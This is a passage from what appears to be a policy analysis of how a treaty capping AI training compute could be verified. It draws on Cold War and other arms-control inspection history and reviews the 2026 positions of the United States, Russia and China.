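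[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Suppose an attempt has a 10% chance of success and costs 1, the savings are 10, and success is worth 50. The right-hand side is then 4 and the left-hand side is 1 + 9τ, so A must detect at least a third of failed attempts. If success is worth 80 instead, A must detect at least two-thirds.

Sometimes A can reach this minimum with satellites and spies, so the two states can agree without inspections. Otherwise B has to open its sites, and what A's inspectors learn may help A in a war or an arms race. Beyond some level of openness, A would gain more by using this knowledge than by keeping the agreement, so B refuses to go that far. In the example, suppose B's limit is the openness at which A detects half of failed attempts. Any detection rate between a third and a half will then support an agreement if success is worth 50, but no rate will if success is worth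 80.

The model also implies that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, the two states could always reach a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. This may not hold for a compute cap. In the model, a state that expects to do well in a race can demand a better settlement in return for restraint, but it is hard to see what China could offer the United States to give up its lead in AI. The model also treats arming only as a cost, while companies could earn a lot from the AI systems that a cap would forbid. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must be seriously open to a deal before asking how to enforce one makes sense.

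### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman discuss the case of Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991, when the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office responsible for his personal security. That office had also hidden the weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to visit it. But the United States was also trying to have Saddam overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons to hide. Members of a compute treaty could make the same mistake about a government that closed a room to protect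 a military secret.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, and spies could easily see it in the dockyard. Limits on aircraft would have required inspections, because factories could quickly switch from civilian to military planes. The British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

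The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited missiles in the 1970s, after satellites had made them easier to count. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles needed inspections because those missiles were small and mobile. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them itself. Negotiators later agreed on narrower access, including a sensor at a Soviet factory that could detect a banned missile without revealing technical details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also come to believe that their generals were mainly hiding waste and incompetence.

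The arms races in these three cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. But Coe and Vaynman chose the cases, so the figure does not show how often fear of exposure prevents an agreement. Iraq is also an extreme example, since few governments are asked to admit inspectors from a country trying to overthrow them. The missile treaty is more encouraging for a compute cap, because better inspection rules helped make an agreement possible.

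### Where AI data centres fit

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose comparison of missiles and fermenters Daley uses, explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. They look at distinguishability, meaning how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When uses are hard to distinguish, inspectors have to look more closely. When the technology is highly integrated, a closer look reveals more unrelated secrets. Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies with which states have armed themselves, and found this pattern:

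| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970: treaties faced few obstacles of this kind | Warships, tanks and aircraft: treaties relied on intelligence or restricted inspectors' access |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear material: treaties included intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology: almost no treaties |

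They expect AI to belong in the bottom right-hand cell, the "dead zone", and suggest that states limit how they use such technologies instead of what they possess. But their argument concerns military AI software, which may look just like civilian software until someone reads the code. A compute cap applies to every training run above the limit, whatever its purpose, so inspectors don't have to decide whether a model is military. Large clusters are also easier to see than software, but inspectors do have to distinguish training from inference. Data centres are therefore easier to distinguish than AI software but harder than missile silos.

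The bigger problem is that AI computing is integrated with other activities. Daley notes that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Nuclear plants are more isolated. Vaynman and Volpe report that in 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors from the IAEA would steal nuclear technology, but did not mention any risk to their other military secrets.

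Governments could move military and intelligence work out of commercial data centres and into separate buildings. Foreign inspectors could then move fairly freely around the commercial sites, and only the separate buildings would need stricter rules. This would cost money and show rivals which buildings to target in a war, but it would still be better than applying military secrecy to every large data centre in the country.

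### The failed biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the only agreement that Vaynman and Volpe found in the dead zone, and it has no inspectorate. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would have required them to declare relevant sites and accept visits and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the negotiations collapsed.

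One reason American officials gave was that visits could expose companies' confidential information and research on defending against biological attack. Defensive research is especially sensitive because it can show which diseases a country is unprepared for, and from outside it can look like work on a weapon. The officials also doubted that the protocol would catch cheating. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, they thought the inspections would reveal too much without detecting enough.

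Export controls also divided the countries negotiating the protocol. Some developing countries wanted members to relax their controls on exports of biological equipment, and Western exporters refused. Daley lists export controls, commercial confidentiality and biodefence among the causes of failure, along with the technology itself. A compute treaty could face a similar dispute, since China might demand an end to American controls on chip exports in return for admitting inspectors.

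Commercial secrecy alone need not prevent an agreement. The chemical industry is spread throughout the economy and has many trade secrets, but governments agreed on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993. Vaynman and Volpe explain that chemical weapons had few military uses and that industry won limits on inspections to protect its secrets. AI companies could probably win similar limits, but military work on the same chips would be harder to accommodate.

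### Better analysis for inspectors and spies

Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) examines how new technology changes the trade-off. Better satellites make agreements easier, because states can photograph sites without anyone's consent, whether or not there is a treaty. Equipment inside a site helps only if the host can confirm what it collects, which Vaynman calls demonstrable control. Hosts have good reason to insist on this, since American and Soviet inspection teams routinely included intelligence staff and both governments quietly accepted this.

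Daley argues that AI will make the problem worse, because software that finds an illegal training run can also find secrets in harmless-looking data. Regular reports on chip use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and fault records could show how reliable a country's computing power is. Combined with satellite images and hiring news, these data might suggest when a new model is due. A rival could also store the data and analyse them years later with better software, just as inspectors could use old records to find past violations.

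This can start a feedback loop. The host fears what the rival might infer with its software, so it releases less data. Inspectors then know less about compliance, and treaty opponents in the rival country use the remaining doubt to demand more access, which makes the host more afraid of spying. Daley therefore thinks better monitoring technology can make agreement harder.

Suppose inspectors need ten kinds of records to check compliance and the host can safely release twelve. Better software lets inspectors manage with six. If the host can still safely release eight, an agreement is possible with less intrusion than before. But if the same software can extract so much that the host can safely release only four, no agreement suits both. Daley gives good reasons to expect both effects but doesn't measure which is larger. Harack (2026) is more optimistic, arguing in *AI Verification* that new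 tools could make AI agreements credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies.

Daley's own remedy, which he calls filterability, is that monitoring should separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and that the inspected state should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but adds that this does not show the approach would work across a whole treaty against a hostile state.

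*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes one way to limit what a verifier learns. The verifier asks questions about a company's code, and an auditor running in a protected area of a chip examines the code and returns signed answers. The verifier never sees the code, and a limit on questions means it can extract only about 80 bits per session.

At 80 bits per session, a session every day for a year would reveal less than four kilobytes, and copying an 80-gigabyte model would take 8 billion sessions. But 80 bits are also enough to answer 80 yes-or-no questions, and a laboratory's most valuable secret may be that a certain method works. So members would have to agree on the questions as well as their number. They would also have to trust the chip that protects the code.

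### What a rival would learn, and how to limit it

At a data centre, a rival's inspectors could learn how many chips a country has, how they are connected, how often they fail and which sites do national-security work. At a laboratory, they could read training code, research plans and messages, and learn about failed experiments, which the rival could then avoid repeating. Both places may hold copies of a model's weights, the parameters needed to run it.

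The Chemical Weapons Convention already has managed-access rules for sensitive sites. A host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers, and may limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present. A compute treaty could adapt these rules as follows:

| Secret | Rule to protect it | What a rival would still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Inspectors bring in and take out no storage devices, and any tests run on the host's premises | Perhaps the size of the model |
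| Training methods | Software that both sides have approved reads the code and reports only possible violations | Hints from the answers, and any code that people have to read |
| Military and intelligence work | The host covers screens and replaces the names of jobs and users with numbers, and secret work runs in separate halls | Where the halls are and roughly how many chips they use |
| Computing capacity | Inspectors keep site reports confidential, and the host releases records of faults only after a delay | The number and type of chips |

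The rules for protecting model weights look the strongest, because inspectors can check most things without copying a model. Computing capacity is the hardest to protect, because inspectors have to count the chips and the count is itself the secret. The host can only limit who sees it. Vaynman (2021) calls the trade-off between verification and secrecy immutable in such cases, because the same information proves compliance and exposes a weakness.

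Whole-lab inspection, in which foreign inspectors read a company's code and messages, conflicts with most of these rules. Software could scan the material first and pass a few suspicious passages to a person, who would read them in a guarded room. This would protect far more of the company's secrets than giving inspectors accounts on its network, but inspectors would lose the chance to notice anything the software wasn't programmed to look for.

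Any area protected from inspection could be used to hide chips. If a host shielded 5% of the chips at a site with 100,000 H100s, those 5,000 chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days at 40% utilisation. A host should therefore be allowed to hide what a military computing job is about, but not how many chips it uses or how much data they exchange. For example, inspectors could stay out of the military hall but check that its racks have only slow cables between them. This would make large training runs difficult without revealing what the military was doing.

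### Whether the secrets leak anyway

AI Frontiers argues that inspections would give away little because rival states can already steal most of what AI companies know. Employees move between companies, publish research and discuss breakthroughs in internal chats. Foreign governments can bribe or threaten insiders, break into networks and hide spyware in hardware before a company buys it. A country that raced ahead would soon lose its secrets to its rival, even without inspections.

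These are plausible routes for espionage, but AI Frontiers does not measure how much information gets through them. That amount matters less than how much inspections would add, and inspections could make a large difference just by revealing secrets sooner. If spies usually obtained a new training method after six months and inspectors saw it on the first day, the company would lose six months of its lead, which is most or all of the lead that Sacks thinks America has over China.

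If spies could see everything inside a rival's laboratories, they could also see whether the rival was keeping to the cap. Coe and Vaynman's model implies that the two governments could then agree without inspections, as the naval powers did between the wars. AI Frontiers could answer that stealing a method takes one successful break-in, while checking compliance requires constant access. That is a good answer, but it means inspectors would see much that spies miss, including day-to-day information about staff, capacity and plans.

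The claim is most convincing for secrets that keep their value after a single theft, such as a commercial model's weights or an established training method. It is weaker for capacity and research plans, which change constantly. It is weakest for military work, because AI Frontiers' evidence concerns companies, and armed forces can restrict who works on a project much more tightly. If companies improved their security, an inspection would reveal more that the rival did not already know, though AI Frontiers expects that keeping state spies out would remain extremely difficult.

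### Two inspecting states or thirty

When only two states inspect each other, each has to consider only what one known rival might do with the information. Each also has something to lose by misusing its access, because the other's inspectors are in its own data centres. In a treaty with thirty members, a host state has to consider 29 governments with different interests, most of which have no leading AI laboratory of their own to protect.

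Inspections can reveal damaging secrets even to friendly countries. During the interwar talks, Britain feared that inspections would show France how little the British promise to help defend it against Germany was worth. The United States worried that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines. Information that is harmless for one country to have may be damaging for another to have, so the host has to set its rules for the country that could do the most harm with it.

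Giving more governments full access also makes a leak more likely. Suppose each government with access has a 5% chance each year of leaking something important, and that these risks are independent. The annual chance of at least one leak is then 5% with one foreign government, 37% with nine, and 77% with 29. A leak would also be harder to trace. If an American secret reached a competitor and only China had seen it, Washington would know whom to blame. If 29 governments had seen it, each could blame the others, so the threat of losing access would deter them much less.

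An inspection agency could limit who sees its findings by telling members only whether a state was complying. Coe and Vaynman accept that this could avoid the trade-off in principle, but governments would have to trust that the agency was impartial and that no rival had infiltrated it. Iraq had good reason not to trust the UN inspectors. An agency with staff from thirty countries would have to guard against infiltration by each country's intelligence service.

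Chennery and colleagues' advice to start with bilateral agreements therefore also makes sense for protecting secrets. If more countries joined, the United States and China could keep seeing the detailed evidence from each other's largest sites, while other members received the chip totals and a signed finding on compliance. If the American and Chinese inspectors disagreed, the other members would at least know that something might be wrong.

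## How Washington and Moscow opened their sites to each other, and why the inspections stopped

Washington and Moscow failed for 25 years to agree on inspections of each other's missile bases. Their inspectors then visited those bases in most years from 1988 to 2020, although the two governments had more to hide from each other than most rivals do. They have carried out no such visits since March 2020. These reversals are the best available evidence on when a great power lets a rival's inspectors in.

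### The test ban of 1963

In early 1963, talks on a complete nuclear test ban were stuck on how many suspicious tremors inspectors could investigate each year. Khrushchev still offered three, while Washington demanded seven, down from about twenty. Khrushchev thought American negotiators had already hinted that they would accept three, and he resented the higher number. Daley notes that the two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, so the talks might have failed even if both sides had settled on five.

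A rough calculation shows how much four more inspections would have helped. Suppose the Soviet Union had 50 suspicious tremors in a year, five of them were secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random. Three inspections would have a 28% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 55% chance. Seven is clearly better, but neither would give certainty. Moscow's fear of spying does not explain the gap between three and seven very well either, since a government that can tolerate three visits by foreign officers can probably tolerate seven.

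The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect a violation from outside. Both countries went on testing underground for more than 25 years.

### Limits that satellites could check

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, avoided inspections by limiting what satellites could count. The 1972 interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers, meaning silos and submarine launch tubes. It did not limit warheads or stored missiles. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means, such as satellites, or hide things from them.

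SALT II, which the two leaders signed in 1979 but the US Senate never approved, also limited missiles with several warheads. Satellite images cannot show how many warheads are under a nose cone, so the negotiators agreed that if a type of missile had ever carried several warheads in a flight test, every missile of that type would count as carrying several.

A compute cap could copy this rule by treating every cluster as if it spent all its time on training. Inspectors would not have to read any code, but the cap would become a limit on the size of data centres, including those that only answer customers' questions. The limit would also have to be generous, because satellites reliably find only clusters of about 10,000 chips or more.

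### What changed by 1987

Satellites could not reliably count the Soviet SS-20, a truck-mounted missile that could reach Western Europe from deep inside the Soviet Union. Moscow walked out of talks on these weapons in November 1983, when new American missiles began to arrive in Western Europe. Four years later Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that let American inspectors live beside a Soviet missile factory.

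The timing suggests that Gorbachev was a large part of the reason Moscow accepted inspections. He took office in March 1985, and in September 1986 his government agreed at a conference in Stockholm to inspections of military activities on Soviet soil, which earlier Soviet leaders had refused. He could also overrule the armed forces. When a West German teenager landed a small plane beside Red Square in May 1987, Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace his defence minister.

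Economic pressure explains less, because the Soviet economy was already stagnating under the leaders who refused inspections, and scrapping a class of missiles saved little compared with total military spending. The economy probably matters more as a reason Gorbachev wanted a calmer relationship with the West.

Relations had improved since 1983, but they improved much faster after the treaty, so the improvement was partly a result of it. The two governments still distrusted each other in 1987, which is why they wrote such detailed inspection rules.

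The breakthrough came with these missiles partly because giving them up did little to weaken either country militarily. The treaty removed only about 4% of the two nuclear arsenals, and each country could still reach the same targets with other weapons. Moscow also got the removal it badly wanted of American Pershing II missiles, which could hit Soviet territory from West Germany within minutes. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that the two countries accepted inspections of these missiles before they accepted them for long-range missiles, where more was at stake. In Baker's account, all of the strongest nuclear inspection systems followed weaker ones.

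Nobody can fully separate these causes in a single case, but the later treaties offer a partial test. Boris Yeltsin's government carried out START, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, and Dmitry Medvedev signed its successor, New START, in 2010, when Putin was prime minister. Moscow therefore did not need a reformer to continue inspections, though it may have needed one to begin them.

### The INF inspections

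The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty took effect in June 1988 and banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The total ban made the inspectors' work easier, because a single banned missile was a violation. Inspectors under a compute cap will not have this advantage if the treaty allows smaller training runs on the same chips.

Each side gave the other a list of its missiles and launchers with their locations. Inspectors checked these lists during the first months, watched the destruction of the missiles and confirmed that bases had closed. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, of which 1,846 were Soviet.

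Each side could also visit listed sites at short notice, up to 185 times over thirteen years. The visiting team named the site only after landing, and the host then had nine hours to take the team there. The treaty did not let inspectors search anywhere they liked, so each side still depended on its satellites and spies to find undeclared missiles.

The host sometimes had to make its weapons visible to the other side's satellites. During the treaty's first three years, each side could ask the other six times a year to open the roofs of the garages at a base for mobile long-range missiles and leave the launchers in view for twelve hours. A compute treaty could, for example, require a host to uncover the cooling equipment of a suspicious building within a few hours of a request. This would be less intrusive than admitting a team and would not use up a challenge inspection.

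### What the monitors at Votkinsk did

The most intrusive measure was portal monitoring, in which inspectors permanently watch everything that leaves a site through its gates. According to Leklem and Maheshwari, thirty Americans spent thirteen years at the Votkinsk factory watching every truck to confirm that none carried an SS-20, a missile with several warheads. They write that Soviet inspectors did the same at a Hercules plant in Utah.

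This account is broadly right, but it differs from the treaty in ways that matter to anyone who wants to copy the treaty. The treaty allowed at most thirty monitors. They could examine only vehicles large enough to hold a banned missile or its longest stage, which excluded most trucks. The ban depended on a missile's range, so it would have covered the SS-20 even with a single warhead. The Americans chose Votkinsk because it assembled the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like the SS-20's. In Utah, the Soviet monitors looked for Pershing II stages because the plant there had made the missile's rocket motors.

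The INF inspections lasted thirteen years and ended in 2001, but the Americans stayed at Votkinsk until December 2009 because START continued the monitoring.

The American inspectors could pass missiles through an X-ray scanner and, up to eight times a year, look inside a launch canister. In March 1990, during a dispute over how the scanner should work, the Soviet side sent several missiles out of the plant without a scan, and the two governments had to settle the matter. To avoid a similar dispute, members of a compute treaty should agree on how their sensors will work before the first inspectors arrive.

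Portal monitoring would suit a chip factory better than a data centre. Only a few plants package advanced AI chips, and everything they make has to leave through a gate. Monitors could count the chips there and record their serial numbers. They would also have to check small vehicles, which the INF monitors ignored, because a van can carry a thousand chips.

### New START

New START took effect in February 2011, 14 months after START had expired. It dropped portal monitoring. Russia had complained that the burden was uneven, because Votkinsk was still turning out new missiles while American factories gave Russian monitors little to watch. A compute treaty would have a similar problem with the United States, which would receive far more visits than it made. The table compares the two systems:

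| | INF Treaty | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for each side | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers |
| Short-notice inspections a year by each side | 20 for three years, 15 for five, 10 for five | 18 |
| Minimum notice before the team arrived in the country | 16 hours | 32 hours |
| Full exchange of data | Every six months | Every six months |
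| Resident monitors | Up to 30 at one factory | None |

Ten of the 18 yearly inspections under New START were at bases with deployed weapons, and the other eight were at places such as storage sites and repair plants. At a missile base, the host told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors chose one missile, and the host opened it with a cover over each warhead, so the inspectors could count the warheads without seeing their design. Every missile and bomber had its own identification number, and each side had to notify the other when it moved one between bases.

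Checking one missile per visit can still reveal cheating over time. If Russia had put extra warheads on 10% of its missiles, and the Americans had used all ten of their yearly inspections to check missiles, they would have had a 65% chance of finding at least one of them in a year and a 96% chance in three years. That is fast enough for warheads, which stay on their missiles for years, but too slow for training runs that last only days.

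The US State Department counted 328 inspections by the two sides together and more than 25,000 notifications. The combined quota was 36 inspections a year, or 324 over nine full years, so both governments used nearly all of it. Inspections had become routine by the time Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and they continued at close to the full rate through the six years of very bad relations that followed.

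Baker finds no known major failure in the INF, START and New START verification systems, and says they detected the few known attempts at serious violations, though this record would not include violations that went undetected.

### Why the inspections stopped

The INF Treaty's ban was permanent, but the right to inspect expired in 2001, so neither side could demand a visit during the dispute that ended the treaty. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia replied that the missile's range was under 500 kilometres, and accused the United States of installing launchers in Romania that could fire cruise missiles.

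In January 2019 Russia showed foreign officials a launch canister for the missile. The Americans stayed away, arguing that a display on the ground could not show how far the missile flew. The United States left the treaty that August. American intelligence had found the missile, but Russia kept it despite five years of accusations. A compute treaty should at least keep its inspections for as long as the cap is in force.

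New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia invaded Ukraine before the two sides could agree to restart them. In August 2022 Moscow closed its sites to American inspectors, saying that Western sanctions and airspace closures prevented its own teams from travelling to the United States. Washington denied this. Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023 but promised to respect the limits on weapons, and the United States later withheld most of its own data in response.

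Putin complained that Ukraine had attacked Russian bomber bases with Western help and that the Americans now wanted to inspect those bases. He may have been looking for an excuse, but an inspector's report on a base would help someone planning an attack. A government at war could raise the same objection to inspections of a data centre that does military work, especially if the inspectors came from a country that was arming its enemy.

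The United States could still count Russian silos and submarines by satellite, but not the warheads on each missile. In January 2025 the State Department reported that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024, and a few inspections might have shown whether it had.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Its expiry left the two largest nuclear arsenals without any limits for the first time in more than half a century, according to Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026). Portal Obronny's *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START* reports that Putin had offered to keep to the limits while negotiators worked on a new agreement, but that Trump refused.

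Some older arrangements survive, though they do not require either side to admit inspectors. ECFR's *From declaration to feasibility* explains that the United States and Russia still notify each other of certain missile launches and run nuclear risk reduction centres around the clock. On 11 September 2001 the Americans used the link between these centres to assure the Kremlin that their defensive measures were not aimed at Russia.

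Talks on a new treaty have not begun. In September the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said dialogue with Washington on strategic stability "does not exist" and would depend on whether the United States recognised the need to improve relations (state outlet Sputnik, *Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Says No Dialogue With US on Strategic Stability*, 2026). Putin said on 1 October that Russia was ready to return to arms-control talks. Moscow had received no answer by 20 October (Russian business daily Ведомости, *Рябков*, 2026).

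### The meeting in Shenzhen

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first meeting of the three countries' leaders. *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (The Moscow Times, 2026) cites a South China Morning Post report, published before the meeting, of talks on a joint commitment to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals. Dmitry Stefanovich, a Russian arms-control researcher, told Lenta.ru that AI in critical weapons systems was not a useful topic for the three leaders (*Целесообразность темы ИИ для встречи Трампа, Путина и Си Цзиньпина оценили*, 2026).

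The four points of their declaration, which Xinhua published in *Full text* (2026), concern UN reform, fuel supplies, nuclear weapons and the powers of international courts. On nuclear weapons, the three countries promise a dialogue about reducing risks and preventing proliferation. The text does not mention AI or inspections, and it sets no limits on any weapon.

The US Treasury secretary described an understanding between Trump and Xi, not all three leaders, on keeping humans in charge of military AI. An editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard nonetheless credits the summit with helping the powers do this. Putin said more vaguely that the leaders had discussed AI and agreed to pay attention to some of its uses to prevent security threats, according to ПРАЙМ's *Лидеры России, Китая и США договорились о безопасности использования ИИ* (2026).

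The next day Ryabkov said there were no grounds for expecting a formal arms-control dialogue, either with the United States alone or among the three countries, though the meeting might bring a detailed discussion closer. He also thought it would be rash to treat security as only a matter of nuclear weapons when new kinds of weapon were appearing, according to Коммерсантъ's *Рябков* (2026). A future agenda could therefore include AI, but Moscow would probably want to bargain over several military technologies at once, which would slow negotiations on a computing power treaty.

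China is also an obstacle to wider talks. Before Xi's summit with Trump and Putin, Putin's spokesman said Russia was ready to discuss nuclear disarmament but Beijing opposed putting it on the agenda, according to Коммерсантъ's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026). Xi did propose regular high-level exchanges and a way for the three countries to communicate in a crisis, as Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*.

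### What Russia could gain or obstruct

Putin told reporters in Shenzhen that Russia had "global advantages" in AI and linked them to its energy supply, according to TASS's *Russia has global advantages in AI development sphere*. Cheap electricity helps to run data centres, but Russia first needs chips to put in them. Key4biz's *Trump* notes that Russia lacks the industrial capacity of the United States and China across the AI supply chain, and that sanctions limit its access to Western components.

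Russia's total computing power for AI is uncertain, but even a small amount would matter under a low cap. In 2021 the largest supercomputer of the Russian company Yandex had about 1,600 Nvidia A100 chips, each roughly a third as fast as an H100. At 40% utilisation, that machine would reach a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two months. If Russia held 0.1% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counts worldwide, it could reach the cap in about a day and a half.

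A cap could suit Russia rather well. It would hold back two countries far ahead of it, and Russia would give up few projects of its own. If members shared out visits by computing power, Russia would host very few inspections, while its engineers could join teams at the largest American sites. It would also take part as an equal of Washington and Beijing, a status Putin clearly values. But he would have to accept limits based on the idea that advanced AI is dangerous, and his public statements are mostly about using it. On 26 November he again spoke of broad international cooperation in applying AI, including in social policy, as ПРАЙМ reported in *Путин рассказал, что на саммите АТЭС обсуждалось сотрудничество в области ИИ* (2026).

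Russia has tied much of its AI diplomacy to China. A joint declaration by Xi and Putin in May listed AI as an area for further cooperation, according to Gulf Today (2026), and Russia belongs to the China-led World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Russia would have a reason to accept a cap if China did, but would be unlikely to sign without China.

If Russia stayed outside a treaty, it could undermine it by buying smuggled chips, letting a foreign developer run a forbidden project on its territory, or using its Security Council veto to protect a violator. If it joined, it might demand an end to sanctions on chips before admitting inspectors, or stop the inspections during a dispute about something else, as it did with New START and the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe.

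The United States and China could still start without Russia, as they would under the MIRI agreement. Under the companion draft's majority rule, Russia would be a member but could not block an inspection alone. If Russia stayed outside with a cluster of 10,000 H100s, the founding members would have about six months to find the cluster before it completed a training run the size of GPT-5's. Better algorithms would shorten that time, so they could not leave Russia out for many years.

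### How much of 1987 remains

As before, Russia would give up little under a limit and could see a stronger rival restrained. The United States and China, by contrast, would have to stop their most advanced work. Daley notes that some nuclear agreements depended partly on the parties accepting parity, which may have no equivalent in an AI race.

Political leadership is the condition most clearly missing in Moscow. Putin could probably overrule his generals as Gorbachev did, but he suspended New START. His offer to keep to its limits suggests that he still sees some value in arms control, though keeping to a limit is much easier than letting American officers check it. Relations are also mixed. Trump and Putin speak warmly of each other, but the war in Ukraine continues and Ryabkov reports no dialogue on strategic weapons.

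Today's negotiators can draw on experience of inspections that those of 1987 lacked. They can borrow tested rules on notice, escorts, data exchange and protecting secrets, and some of the people who used those rules are still available. Baker thinks that with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI rules through chips could become no harder than those nuclear inspectors managed. For instance, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, which was at least as sensitive as the location of a data centre. Baker also expects governments to accept less costly inspection for AI than for nuclear weapons as long as they consider AI a lower priority.

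Baker advises beginning with a limited system that governments can expand quickly when they have the will. ECFR suggests that China set up its own nuclear risk reduction centre and join the United States and Russia in announcing missile launches. The three countries' centres could also exchange notices of serious AI incidents and, later, of large training runs. Russia could take part without opening any data centres to inspectors, and its willingness to send accurate notices would be an early test of whether inspections were worth discussing.

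## Whether the United States would accept inspection

The United States has an estimated 54% of the world's computing capacity, so a compute cap without it would miss more than half of what inspectors need to watch. President Trump opposes international control of AI, and a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Most American data centres are also private property, which foreign officials have no right to enter. A new president could reverse Trump's policy in a day but would still need the Senate's votes and face legal limits on inspecting private property.

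### Trump's position

When AI executives called for slower development in September, Trump replied that the only guardrails AI needed were those of a "STRONG AND SMART" president. He called warnings of catastrophe a "HOAX" and said restrictions would help China, according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*. On 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

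None of these remarks mentions inspectors, but a president who rejects the limit has no reason to let foreigners check compliance with it. Four days before the Shenzhen speech, the United States and nine partners had also promised to cooperate to protect sensitive technology and infrastructure from "undue access, influence, or control" (Tseng 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). A treaty could define its inspectors' access as legitimate, but Washington would have to explain to those partners why it was now giving Chinese engineers access.

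Trump has shown a little openness, saying in the same speech that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. His understanding with Xi on human involvement in military decisions goes slightly further, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included it. Inspectors would need a written rule to check conduct against.

### What the White House Accord leaves unchecked

The administration's main step on AI safety is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the term it now prefers for AI). Trump signed the accord on 29 September with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of control: each company monitors its own models, has an internal team check the monitoring, hires an independent auditor or evaluator, and appoints a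 board committee to oversee the other three layers. The signers say it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

Nothing currently compels companies to adopt the Accord's controls. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, written by a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment, compares the Accord with the agreements that committee negotiates. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable and enforceable, whereas the Accord only states a belief that companies "should" adopt the controls. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

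The companies have since agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

Even if every company met these dates, the Accord would do little to verify a compute cap. It sets no limit on computation and requires no count of chips, so an auditor could confirm that a company's alarms work while the company trained a model of any size. The Accord also leaves out much of the hardware. Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle have 71% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, but only Google and Meta signed.

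The auditors could still be useful later. If Congress turned the Accord into law, it could also require them to check training records and chip inventories. China would not accept an American auditor's findings on trust, but the audits would give its inspectors records to test.

### Support for a slower pace and support for inspection

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter asking for tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nearly 1,400 had signed by mid-September, according to Leicht and Singer, who consider verification tools essential to that goal. The letter therefore supports some of the technical work that inspectors need, but asking for such tools does not imply agreeing to admit Chinese officials.

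Leaders of AI companies have also supported a slower pace. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators, independent outsiders with access to a company's models, logs and internal messages. This is close to whole-lab inspection, except that the evaluators would not work for a rival government. On 30 November he said Anthropic would delay the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. The same day, OpenAI's leaders called for "evolving limits" on how smart AI becomes relative to people, and for shared standards so that cautious developers do not fall behind, according to Phillips (2026) in *Call Me A Radical*. None of these statements endorses inspection by a rival, although Amodei has called the question of what to do if China would not honour a slowdown the "toughest aspect of our situation", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges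 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty*.

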